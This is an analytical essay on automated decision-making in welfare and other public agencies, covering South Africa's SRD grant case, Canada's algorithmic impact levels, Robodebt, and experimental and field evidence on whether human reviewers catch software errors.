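These figures do not show that the checks were accurate. If many better-off people stopped applying, the approval rate should have risen, so an unchanged rate could mean that more people were wrongly refused. The figures also show a problem with correcting errors afterwards, because someone who never gets through the online form receives no decision to appeal.

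The appeal against a refusal was also online, and the rules barred applicants from submitting new evidence. The woman with the funeral money, for example, could not send the agency a letter from the undertaker. The government conceded in the High Court that this appeal was too narrow. According to Roberts (2026), the applicants told the appeal court that the databases had an error rate of 33% and that the agency rejected 99% of appeals. Those are one side's figures, but if they are even roughly right, appeals corrected few of the wrongful refusals. Even if only one in ten appellants had been wrongly refused, a 99% rejection rate would mean that at least nine in ten of those people lost again.

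In January 2025, Twala ruled for the Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants, which had brought the case. GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reports that he ordered the government to accept applications in person, stop counting gifts and one-off payments as income, and progressively raise the grant and the threshold. According to Gaffley, Twala also struck down the regulations authorising the automated bank and database checks.

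The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Herman van Eeden, representing the social development department and the grants agency, said that about 15 million people were on the system and that replacing automation with human intervention would cause "administrative paralysis". He acknowledged that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people, but said those people could appeal and have their information corrected. The judges asked why people too poor to buy a phone could not get help at the agency's offices. The court reserved judgment, and the department was still waiting for the ruling when it later briefed Parliament, according to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*. By then, the government had extended the grant to March 2028.

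Van Eeden has a point about scale. If an official spent ten minutes a month on each of 15 million people, the agency would need about 19,000 officials, each working 1,600 hours a year. But the applicants did not ask for that. Their lawyer, Jason Brickhill, said in-person applications would be an extra option for the minority who cannot apply online. Proper appeals would also be affordable. If 6.5 million of the 15 million are refused each month, one in ten of them appeals, and an official spends half an hour on each appeal, the agency would need about 2,400 officials.

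The South African system lacked safeguards that supporters of automation usually promise. German law would have required the agency to consider the explanation of the funeral money, and Finnish law would have let the woman request a correction free of charge and have a person decide it. The case is therefore weak evidence against automation with good correction, but stronger evidence that a government under pressure to save money may automate refusals and neglect appeals. According to allAfrica, the campaigners accuse the government of doing this deliberately. The Treasury defends the checks as a safeguard against fraud and waste, and says it cannot afford a wider grant.

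### Automating the correction as well

An agency short of appeal officials may be tempted to automate their work too. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes a plan by Nevada's employment department to have a generative AI tool draft rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and evidence. The tool recommends whether to approve, deny or modify a claim and includes an analysis. The department expected it to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes.

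The software reads the evidence, weighs it and writes the reasons, but a human referee, the official who rules on the claim, must review every recommendation and sign the ruling before it is issued. Five minutes is enough time to read a short draft but not to check it against the transcript of a long hearing. If the referee disagrees, she revises the document and the department investigates the discrepancy, which could help it find faults in the tool but also makes disagreeing more trouble than signing.

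Supporters of full automation justify a fast first decision by pointing to a careful second one. Nevada's arrangement is small, but it matters to this argument because, if the referee relies on the draft, software may shape the decision at both stages. The French rule against deciding a challenge by algorithm alone is meant to prevent this.

### When correction afterwards is good enough

In the invented benefits agency, the software wrongly flagged 9,950 eligible people. Suppose that one in five of them asks for a correction and that officials put nine in ten of those cases right. Then 1,791 people recover their money and 8,159 do not. A reviewer who checked every flag before payment stopped, and caught only one wrong flag in five, would have protected 1,990. In general, correction on request rescues more people than prior review only if

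share who challenge × share of those challenges that succeed > share of errors that prior review would catch.

Correction on request is cheaper because officials would review only the requests from the 1,990 wrongly flagged people, and from ineligible people who also challenge their flags, instead of all 14,450 flags. It can also be more accurate in each case, since the person who complains brings facts that were not in the file. But even people whose challenges succeed go without money while they wait, unless the agency keeps paying them.

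The share of people who challenge a decision depends mostly on choices the agency makes. More people will challenge if the decision letter names the data used, if they can reply by phone or in person, and if a challenge is free. The share who succeed depends on whether officials are allowed to consider new evidence and have time to read it. An agency that traces each successful challenge to its cause can also correct the same error for people who never complained.

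Even with all of this in place, some people will not challenge a wrong decision because they are ill, afraid of the agency or convinced that the computer must be right. Huq wrote that the individuals affected may be "too erratic and uncertain a safeguard" to keep automated systems in check, and suggested frequent audits instead. He was arguing against a right to a human decision, but his doubt applies equally to a right to ask for correction. Germany's random checks of tax returns do not depend on anyone complaining, so they can find errors that the people affected never noticed.

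## The case for controlling agencies rather than relying on individual reviewers

Germany's random checks work only if someone orders them and someone acts on the results. Dana Marsh's reviewer can do neither, and neither can Marsh. People who want institutions to control these systems therefore focus on agency leaders' decisions, such as whether to adopt the software, how to test it and when to switch it off.

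Green (2022) reached this position in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* after examining 41 documents that call for human oversight. Twenty-three were laws or bills, eight were policy guidance, and ten concerned American risk-scoring tools for criminal justice and child welfare. He sorted them by the role they give people.

| What the policy asks for | Documents | Example | Green's objection |
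| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No significant decision made "solely" by a machine | 20 | Article 22 of the GDPR | An agency can escape the rule by adding a nominal human |
| Human discretion in the decision | 14 | A child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose scores supervisors may disregard | People are bad at judging which outputs to override |
| "Meaningful" human involvement | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | No document defines the term, and the measures proposed rarely improve decisions |

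Documents that ask for "meaningful" involvement generally expect a reviewer to understand how the system works, weigh all the relevant information and have the power to disagree with the system. Some regulators have since become more specific. The Dutch regulator, for example, now expects reviewers to consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). Green argues that reviewers can't meet such expectations.

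He bases this claim mainly on experiments, but also argues that the task makes little sense. An agency buys a model because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to spot its mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction themselves. This reasoning is less convincing for a data match. Marsh's reviewer can phone the warehouse and learn something that was never in the file, so she doesn't have to be better than the software at comparing records.

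### How human review shifts the blame

Green thinks that human oversight would let agency leaders avoid responsibility even if reviewers were reliable. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a suspect. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and noted that the detective and a commanding officer had been disciplined. The companies behind the software also blamed its operators. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective should have investigated properly, but the department's leaders chose to use a system with that error rate.

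In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular. There is no reason to use a score that isn't allowed to change any sentence, so a court that permits one has to ask whether it is good enough to influence sentencing.

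Officials and courts in these cases used human review to defend a system, but the cases don't show that anyone would have abandoned the system without that defence. An agency with no reviewers could still blame its vendor. There is therefore less evidence that oversight rules cause agencies to adopt bad software than that the rules help agencies excuse it afterwards.

### Justifying a system and getting permission

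Green wants agencies to pass two stages before they use an algorithm in high-stakes decisions. In the first, the agency writes a report explaining why the algorithm is appropriate. Green would ban some uses, including facial recognition by police. For the rest, whether an algorithm is appropriate depends on how much discretion the decision needs and whether rigorous tests show that the algorithm is accurate and fair.

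| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides most or all of it | People decide most or all of it, with the algorithm's help only where research shows a benefit |
| **Untrustworthy algorithm** | People decide most or all of it, with the algorithm's help only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |

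Cases like Marsh's need little discretion, but the data match behind them is unreliable. Her agency would have to leave these cases mainly to officials until it could show that officials and software do better together.

The report must also contain evidence that the proposed human oversight works. Green suggests testing it first on members of the public, because that is quick and cheap, and then on the officials who will do the job. Marsh's agency could take 200 old flags, determine whether each was correct, and have caseworkers review them under normal time limits. If 138 of the flags were wrong and the caseworkers caught 28, review would leave 110 wrong flags in place, and the agency would have to fix the match or drop the plan. Green found no policy that required such a test before a system went into use.

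In the second stage, the agency publishes its report and waits for the public or an elected body to approve it. Green's local model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to report on the uses and effects of a surveillance technology, discuss the report at an open meeting and get the city council's permission before using the technology. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the notice-and-comment procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes comments and explains how it responded. This gives the public less power than the Cambridge ordinance because the agency still makes the final decision, although courts can check whether it took the comments seriously.

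### Canada's four levels

Canada's federal government requires some of what Green proposes. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, first issued in 2019, sets duties for departments according to how much harm a system could do. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* states that the directive covers software that only assists an officer, so a department can't avoid it by adding someone to sign the decisions.

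The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire that a department has to complete when it starts designing a system and again before launch. The department then has to publish the final results. The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 77. The score, as a percentage, determines the system's impact level.

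| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Likely impact | Little or none; brief and reversible | Moderate; short-term and probably reversible | High; ongoing and hard to reverse | Very high; permanent |
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Human involvement | Not required | Not required | A person makes the final decision | A person makes the final decision |
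| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation, recurring courses and proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | The department's deputy head | The Treasury Board |

The table lists the duties in the directive as it stood before June 2025. The government then amended it to strengthen transparency, senior officials' accountability and testing, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

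Near the boundaries between levels, the scoring lets a department use one set of safeguards to avoid another, though it is reasonable to reward safeguards. Suppose a system scores 90 risk points out of 169, or 53%, which puts it in Level III. If the department's answers about safeguards earn at least 80% of the available points, it may deduct 15% from the risk score. That leaves 76.5 points, or 45%, and the system drops to Level II, where a person no longer has to make the final decision and the deputy head no longer has to approve the system. Departments must also choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know the true one, so ignorance about a risk can lower the level.

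Expert review is a partial check on this. A department can satisfy the review requirement by publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal, or by consulting an academic, a government expert or a paid contractor and publishing the findings. Under guidance from the Government of Canada (2025), the department selects the reviewers, who may hesitate to embarrass the office that chose them.

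The directive relies more heavily on the final human decision than Green's proposal does. It requires such a decision for the most harmful systems and training for the people who make it, but it doesn't require departments to measure how many errors those people catch. Elected politicians approve only Level IV systems, through the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers that also oversees government spending.

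### What a public register allows people to do

Amsterdam and Helsinki were among the first cities to publish registers of the algorithms they use. Canada released a register of AI in its federal government in November 2025. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 entries, which came from 42 of the more than 200 federal departments and agencies. They found that 86% of the systems were for internal use. Internal systems can still harm the public, since officials may use them to decide whom to investigate. According to the register, the border agency's name-search tool flags high-risk travellers and goods and draws on 28 banks of personal data.

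Each entry gives the system's purpose, developer and users, and about three-quarters also specify its data sources. Das and colleagues found that entries rarely explain how staff learn to interpret an output or recognise a failure, and that many don't mention that the software can be wrong. One system checks identity documents for people who need a social insurance number "when certain criteria are met", according to its entry. An applicant whose documents failed the check couldn't tell from the entry which criteria she had missed.

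Das and colleagues conclude that the register offers "visibility without contestability". A traveller can learn from it that the border agency has a name-search tool, but not whether the tool flagged her or how to dispute the flag. They studied only the register, not the systems, so they can't show that the traveller has no remedy elsewhere. The directive separately requires departments to tell people how they can challenge a decision, but she would struggle to challenge a name match she didn't know about.

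*Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) explains this gap by distinguishing a duty on an agency from a right that a person can invoke. North Carolina directs its agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but the same document states that it creates no enforceable right, so a person who isn't notified can't rely on it to demand a notice. Inventories also seem to survive changes of policy better than protections do. The U.S. government has required agencies to list their AI systems since 2020. In 2024 it also required them to notify people and let them opt out, but it dropped both of those requirements in April 2025.

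Gaikwad and colleagues warn that registers may win public trust before people have any way to challenge a decision. They present this as a risk for others to test, and their evidence is limited to nine interviews and 49 policy documents. A register can still help a journalist or a claimant's lawyer find out which systems to ask about, even if it gives the claimant no remedy.

### When the government wants the savings

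Prior assessment can become paperwork, particularly when the department that wants the system fills in the form. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a review that found public evidence of compliance with fewer than 40% of 45 federal AI requirements in the United States. Some agencies may have complied without leaving a public record, but outsiders couldn't tell. Green would ask for test results instead of assurances. A department can write that "trained officers review all flags" without checking anything, but it would have to run a test to honestly report that officers caught 28 of 138 wrong flags.

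Terry Carney, an emeritus professor of law at the University of Sydney, raises a more serious objection in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026). He argues that safeguards before launch are likely to fail in agencies that decide cases on a mass scale, because the government wants the system and controls how it is introduced. Robodebt was meant to save A$4 billion or more. Carney thinks no government will publicise a savings measure of that size in advance, so consultation can begin only after ministers have announced it and counted the savings. By then, officials tend to use consultation to approve a plan they have already made. He accepts that public hearings before an independent body, like those for planning permission, would probably be adequate, but says governments have never seriously considered them, partly because of cost and delay.

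Robodebt also shows how quickly such a scheme can cause harm. Officials had previously raised about 20,000 debts a year, and the automated scheme raised 20,000 a week. It eventually produced 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people.

Carney's objection applies to Canada too, because the ministers who must approve the riskiest systems also have to control spending. One reply is that a legislature could make automated decisions invalid unless it had first approved the system, so that ministers could not keep the savings from an unapproved one. That would work best where the legislature is willing to refuse the government, which is less likely when the governing party has a secure majority. Carney himself suggests launching large schemes as trials that officials must revise in response to users' complaints. He admits that the finance department would have to accept smaller savings.

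Carney also rejects sorting welfare systems by risk, as Canada does. Australia's benefits agency miscalculated at least 100,000 payments because its computers misapplied the law on earnings that straddled two payment periods. Each fortnight's error was usually small, so an assessor looking at a single decision might have called the system low-risk. But the errors added up to large sums. Green's plan has the same weakness, because it covers only decisions above a certain level of seriousness. An agency could reduce the problem by estimating the total loss if the software made the same mistake for everyone for a year. It would still have to decide how large a loss matters, and Carney doubts that officials can judge this for people who live on very little.

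### Who can pause a system after approval

Both of Green's stages come before launch, and a system that passes them can still go wrong later, for example when a new employer starts sending payroll files without national insurance numbers. Green wants agencies to keep monitoring their systems, but somebody also needs the authority to stop a system that goes wrong.

In Canada, the directive makes the senior official in charge of a programme responsible for monitoring its results. The Treasury Board can impose consequences on departments that break the rules. The government's chief information officer issues guidance and maintains the questionnaire, but the directive's list of that officer's duties includes no power to suspend a department's system. The department that wanted the system will therefore usually decide whether to pause it.

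Australia's experience suggests that this is too weak. In April 2022, a change in the law let officials choose whether to cancel certain job seekers' payments, where cancellation had previously been mandatory. The employment department did not update its automated system accordingly. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, whose findings Carney summarises, criticised the department for taking 10 months to pause the cancellations after recognising the problem. At Robodebt's rate of 20,000 debts a week, a delay that long would have allowed more than 860,000 further debts.

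Carney therefore wants a regulator that has enforcement powers and looks for harm without waiting for complaints. The Australian government promised in July 2026 to develop a framework for automated decisions, but he found too little detail to be optimistic. A regulator with the power to pause automated decisions would need current error figures to use it well, and an agency might be slow to provide them. The regulator would also have to weigh the cost of a mistaken pause, since payments would continue to ineligible claimants as well as eligible ones.

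A legislature could also make each approval expire after a year. The agency would then have to produce new evidence to keep the system running. If it missed the deadline, the automatic suspensions would stop and claimants' payments would continue.

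## Do human reviewers catch the system's errors?

An agency that must renew a system's approval every year needs evidence that its reviewers catch errors. The easiest figure to produce is the override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined how much help each person could get. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), a report by the digital-rights group Panoptykon Foundation, says that advisers changed the profile in 0.58% of cases. In Spain, police followed the recommendations of VioGén, an algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases, according to an external audit cited by the European Data Protection Supervisor.

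Neither figure measures the quality of the review, because a low override rate can come from accurate software or from passive reviewers. The rate can also miss disagreement, because an adviser may change the answers entered into the software, much as Colorado's eligibility workers did, instead of overriding the profile it produces.

Other evidence from Poland suggests that advisers were not free to disagree with the software. The EDPS describes heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from their own superiors. Advisers in those offices would have changed few profiles even if the software was often wrong.

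### What experiments have found

Unlike override rates, experiments can measure how often reviewers catch errors, because the researchers know which outputs are wrong. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), which the EDPS cites, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from AI. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were about 80% and 20%. This automation bias matters for government because even specialists who could see the evidence often accepted a wrong answer.

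Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision. The outcome depended on who was better to begin with:

| Comparison | Average difference, in standard deviations |
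| --- | --- |
| Person with AI, against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where the person alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat the person | −0.54 |

People therefore usually made better decisions with software than without it, but they tended to do worse than good software did alone. This supports Green's argument against relying on staff to correct a model that outperforms them. But participants in an experiment can usually see only what the researchers show them, whereas Dana Marsh's reviewer can phone the warehouse for more information.

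Reviewers have also failed to correct discrimination. In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, some from a system not designed to do so, and some received none. According to the EDPS's summary, participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. One likely reason is that discrimination is hard to see in a single file. A reviewer may find each of ten rejections plausible and not notice that eight of them went to women.

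*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) distinguishes automation bias from selective adherence, in which people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. In three Dutch experiments, participants made decisions about teachers' contracts after receiving a prediction of how the teachers would perform. Some participants were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others were told that the same prediction came from a human expert.

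The first experiment, with 605 people, found no sign that participants deferred more to the algorithm than to the human expert. The second, with 904, also found none, but participants followed negative advice more often when it concerned a teacher from an ethnic minority, whether the advice came from the algorithm or the expert. The third, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither effect. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, and the researchers suggest the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

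These results don't contradict the mammography study, because Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people trust a machine more than a human adviser, and people can trust both too much. But the remedies differ, since training officials to distrust computers would not have helped the participants in the second experiment, who were just as selective with a human expert's advice.

### Reviewers who noticed something was wrong

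The best evidence that reviewers catch errors comes from a technical fault in a tool used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call screeners there decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse and neglect, and the tool gives each report a risk score from 1 to 20. For a time, the fault caused some of the tool's inputs to be miscalculated, so screeners saw some scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova later worked out the correct scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020).

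Screeners were less likely to follow the tool when the score on the screen was wrong, even for very high scores, where they needed a supervisor's approval to disagree. They had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records themselves, so they had information that did not depend on the faulty calculation, whereas the radiologists had only the image and the suggestion.

The study compared how often screeners followed correct and incorrect scores, which is weaker evidence than a count of the errors they caught. It also can't show whether the screeners' decisions made children safer. But the screeners were officials making real decisions, and they did not simply accept the scores they were shown.

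DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) provides more recent field data from Britain. It covers a machine-learning model that scores requests for advances, which are early payments to people who have just claimed Universal Credit. The model flags high-risk requests, and an employee then approves or refuses them. DWP mixes in requests the model rated low-risk, withholds the risk rating and doesn't tell employees that a model made the referral, so they can't defer to a score.

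DWP compared groups of claimants for the year to March 2025. A figure of 2.00 means that an outcome was twice as common in one group as in the comparison group.

| Group | Comparison group | Flagged by the model | Refused by staff after a flag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
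| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The model flagged people aged 55 to 65 far more often than those aged 35 to 44, but staff refused a much smaller share of the older group's flagged requests. Staff were evidently distinguishing between requests, since every figure in the last column would be 1.00 if they had refused every flagged request. They may have corrected part of the model's over-flagging of older people.

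DWP's measure of accuracy doesn't show whether staff distinguished correctly, because it counts a flag as correct if the employee refused the payment. An employee who wrongly refuses an honest claimant therefore makes the model look more accurate. The figure of 0.97 for non-UK nationals could mean that flags were equally reliable for both groups, or that staff had the same bias against foreign applicants as the model. According to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, staff rejected about 7,000 requests that the model had flagged over three years, which saved less than £5 million. That total also doesn't show how many of the refusals were right.

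### Putting known errors in the queue

An agency can test its reviewers directly by giving them cases to which it already knows the answer. Airports do this with Threat Image Projection, which unpredictably inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of real luggage and tells screeners immediately whether they caught each one. The EDPS checklist of May 2026 recommends running similar tests for automated decisions and recording how accurately and quickly reviewers respond, provided the tests do not harm the reviewers' performance or the people whose cases they handle.

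Suppose reviewers in two offices each handle 14,450 flags and override 2% of them, or 289 per office. A test team hides 400 old cases in each queue, under invented names so that no real payment depends on the result. Earlier inquiries established that 200 of these cases were wrongly flagged and 200 were correctly flagged. Neither office overrides any of the correct flags.

| | Office A | Office B |
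| --- | --- | --- |
| Overrides of real flags | 289 | 289 |
| Known wrong flags caught | 180 of 200 (90%) | 6 of 200 (3%) |
| Estimated wrong flags among the real ones | 289 ÷ 0.90 = 321 | 289 ÷ 0.03 = 9,633 |
| Estimated wrong flags missed | 32 | 9,344 |

Offices A and B have the same override rate, but Office A has accurate software and good reviewers, while Office B has poor software and reviewers who miss nearly every error. The estimate for Office B is rough because its reviewers caught only six of 200 test cases, so their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.4% to 6.4%. Even at 6.4%, more than 4,500 of the office's flags would be wrong, which would give the agency enough evidence to stop relying on these reviewers.

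The test includes 200 correct flags so that a reviewer can't pass by overriding everything. Such a reviewer would catch every wrong flag but also release every payment the agency should have stopped. If reviewers override some correct flags, the agency has to subtract those overrides before it estimates how many real flags were wrong.

If the test cases all contain obvious errors, such as a claimant born in 1850, the office will appear better at catching errors than it is. For errors like Marsh's, the test file should include whatever a reviewer would learn by phoning the employer, given to her only if she asks. Otherwise the test measures whether she can guess from the screen. The agency must also keep testing, because a good result from one month may not last after the tests end. The EDPS notes that people become less vigilant when failures are rare, so the tests themselves may keep reviewers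 alert.

Test cases cannot include kinds of error that the agency has never discovered. The agency could find some of these by interviewing claimants who won their appeals or by fully investigating a random sample of flags.

### Why review fails, and what makes it work

In its 2025 paper, the EDPS lists 12 false assumptions about human oversight. The first two are about the technology, the next seven about how people and systems interact, and the last three about how people behave.

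| Assumption | Why it can fail |
| --- | --- |
| The system will work in the conditions its designers expected | Real cases bring conditions and data that nobody planned for |
| It will hand unusual cases to a person | It may have no means of recognising that a case is unusual |
| Automation does not influence human judgment | A suggestion can steer the reviewer before she has looked at the evidence |
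| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | The person may accept a result because the system produced it |
| Reviewers have the authority to decide | They may fear the consequences if they override a result that turns out to be right |
| People and machines do better together | The pair may combine human slowness and bias with a machine's inflexibility |
| Reviewers have the means to override | The screen may leave out what they need or make it slow to intervene |
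| Explanations improve oversight | A simple explanation can make a wrong result more convincing |
| Oversight makes up for a system's defects | Trained reviewers miss subtle errors, and the organisation may test its software less |
| Reviewers know what to do | Many organisations never say when they should intervene |
| Reviewers are able to do it | People are bad at taking over suddenly after long periods of monitoring |
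| Reviewers have the right intentions | Targets may reward them for speed or savings |

European law relies heavily on explanations, so it is surprising that they may not help reviewers catch errors. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described on paper. When the software recommended the wrong treatment and gave a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians' choices became significantly less accurate. This is a reason to be careful about what reviewers see, but not to withhold the explanation from the person affected, who can check it against what she knows about her own life.

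Several of the other failures happen because reviewers have too little time. The EDPS recommends a maximum workload for each shift, no other duties during review, and rest periods after demanding decisions. In the invented agency, spending 20 minutes on each of the 14,450 flags would take about 4,800 hours, or three officials working 1,600 hours a year. If the agency gives reviewers only 63 seconds per flag, it saves the salaries of fewer than three people, which is little compared with the £3.98 million a month it withholds because of wrong flags.

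Extra time helps only if the reviewer has other evidence to consult. The screeners in Allegheny County could consult the caller and the family's records, but a reviewer who sees only a matched wage total will learn nothing more by looking at it for 20 minutes. The same limit applies to the "four-eyes" principle, under which two people independently check a serious decision. If each catches 20% of wrong flags and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 36%. If both look at the same misleading screen, they will probably miss the same cases, so paying a second reviewer adds very little.

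It is less clear whether reviewers should see the system's score. The EDPS checklist recommends showing the system's confidence in each output, while DWP hides the risk rating from its staff. A score can help a reviewer identify doubtful results, but she may also defer to it instead of judging the case herself. One solution in the EDPS's 2025 paper is for the reviewer to record her own judgment before seeing the system's. This takes longer, but it lets the agency measure how often reviewers change a correct answer to match the system's.

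Habit may weaken review over time. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports from his own research that people came to rely more over time on tools that gave them direct answers. When the tools later gave wrong guidance, these people were less able to detect even obvious errors. He gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear. If he is right, an agency that tests reviewers in their first week will overestimate how well they do in their second year. The EDPS suggests rotating staff between tasks and periodically having them decide cases without the system.

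Formal authority to reject a system's decisions does little if reviewers find it risky to disagree. Robodebt's staff could in theory reject the debts that the system produced, but the EDPS reports that many processed notices without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume over accuracy. The checklist recommends that managers track how many errors reviewers detect, and that the agency record and analyse every override. Analysing only overrides could discourage them, because reviewers who approve everything would never have to explain their decisions. The checklist also proposes sampling perhaps 10% of all logged decisions, which reduces this risk if the sample includes approvals. In the invented agency, auditors would examine about 1,445 flags, most of which reviewers had approved.

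None of this justifies running a system as inaccurate as Office B's. The EDPS says that if software needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm, the organisation should not use it until the design is fixed. Even reviewers who caught 90% of Office B's estimated 9,633 wrong flags would miss 963.

### When software chooses whom to review

Everything so far concerns the decision at the end of a case. In November 2026, DWP disclosed that it was testing a different machine-learning model that helps choose Universal Credit claims for Targeted Case Reviews, where staff check whether the claimant is receiving the right amount. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, the department said that an employee would always make the decision on a selected case, and that some selection criteria had to stay confidential to protect the benefit system.

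A month earlier, an MP had asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of those referrals were upheld, and what the rates were for different groups. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records the minister's reply that the department does not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". The minister gave none of the figures. The reply is consistent with the later disclosure if a case review does not count as a fraud investigation, but an MP who read only the reply would not have learned that software might help decide which claimants have to prove their entitlement.

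Reviews burden claimants even when the employee making the final decision makes no mistakes. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* objects that claimants have to produce documents with minimal explanation. Research by the Administrative Fairness Lab, which IBTimes UK cites, found that 21% of reviews identify a payment error. In the other 79%, reviewers find no error. An accurate final decision can clear these claimants, but only after they have spent time on the review and worried about its outcome.

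The strongest argument for the model is that better selection could reduce that burden. At a success rate of 21%, finding 2,100 payment errors takes 10,000 reviews. If a model doubled the rate to 42%, it would take 5,000 reviews, and 5,000 fewer people would have to send in documents. DWP says the reviews have already saved £1.7 billion, so it is unlikely to abandon them. Choosing claims at random would probably waste more of everyone's time.

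The model could also distribute the reviews unfairly. Suppose it selects 200 of 10,000 UK nationals and, at the ratio DWP found for the Advances model, 454 of 10,000 non-UK nationals. If reviewers find a payment error in 21% of the cases in each group and decide every case correctly, they would clear 158 UK nationals and 359 non-UK nationals. Overrides could not close that gap, because it arises when the model selects cases for review. The reviewers would not see it either, because each handles one claim at a time. The new model may have a smaller disparity than the Advances model, or none.

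Reviewers also never see the claims that the model does not select. If the model misses a common type of error, its success rate among the selected claims can still be high. DWP already sends staff a random sample of low-risk requests to check the Advances model for missed fraud. The same method would work for case reviews, but some people would have to undergo a review only to test the model.

There is little outside evidence. *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026) is the first empirical study of Targeted Case Reviews and draws on interviews with 22 claimants who had been through one. The interviews can show how a review affects people, but 22 are too few to establish whether selection is fair or how often reviewers are wrong.

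DWP may struggle to establish this itself. When it analysed the Advances model, age was the only characteristic protected by British equality law that it measured. It asks optional questions about the others, such as race and disability, but uses the answers only if at least 70% of people respond, and too few of the people the model flagged had done so. IBTimes UK reports that the new trial will follow the department's existing safeguards and equality standards. If response rates stay low, DWP will not be able to tell under those standards whether the model selects people of one ethnic group more often than another.

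## Who gains power when officials can no longer refuse?

A reviewer who rejects a wrong flag also limits what her superiors can do. A minister who wants to stop payments unlawfully needs caseworkers to cooperate. In an agency like Dana Marsh's, where software withholds the money, he needs only the few people who can change the two-month threshold or the matching criterion. Automation may therefore shift power within a government even if it makes no more errors than the officials it replaces.

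### From the counter to the design office

Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, traced this shift in two Dutch agencies, which handled student grants and traffic fines. Officials in the grants department once had great freedom. They gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and the head of the department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education. By the early 1980s, a computer proposed each decision and the official pressed a button to accept it. After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in the forms and the computer decided, and a person assessed an application only if the student objected.

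The freedom to decide moved to system designers, lawyers and policy staff, who had to settle what vague terms meant and which databases to connect. For the student-grant software, for example, they chose an interpretation of the travel-expense rules that an administrative court later rejected. The software applied their interpretation to every student, whereas an official who misread the rules would have affected only her own files.

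Joining databases involves similar choices. If the grants office takes incomes from the tax office, it is efficient for both to define income the same way. Suppose the tax definition includes a parent's one-off redundancy payment and the grants office has always ignored such payments. Connecting the two systems would then reduce some students' grants, although parliament had never voted to reduce them and nobody in either agency had openly debated whether the change was desirable. Bovens and Zouridis regard such choices as a form of legislation, and want parliament to examine them and the public to be able to read the decision trees.

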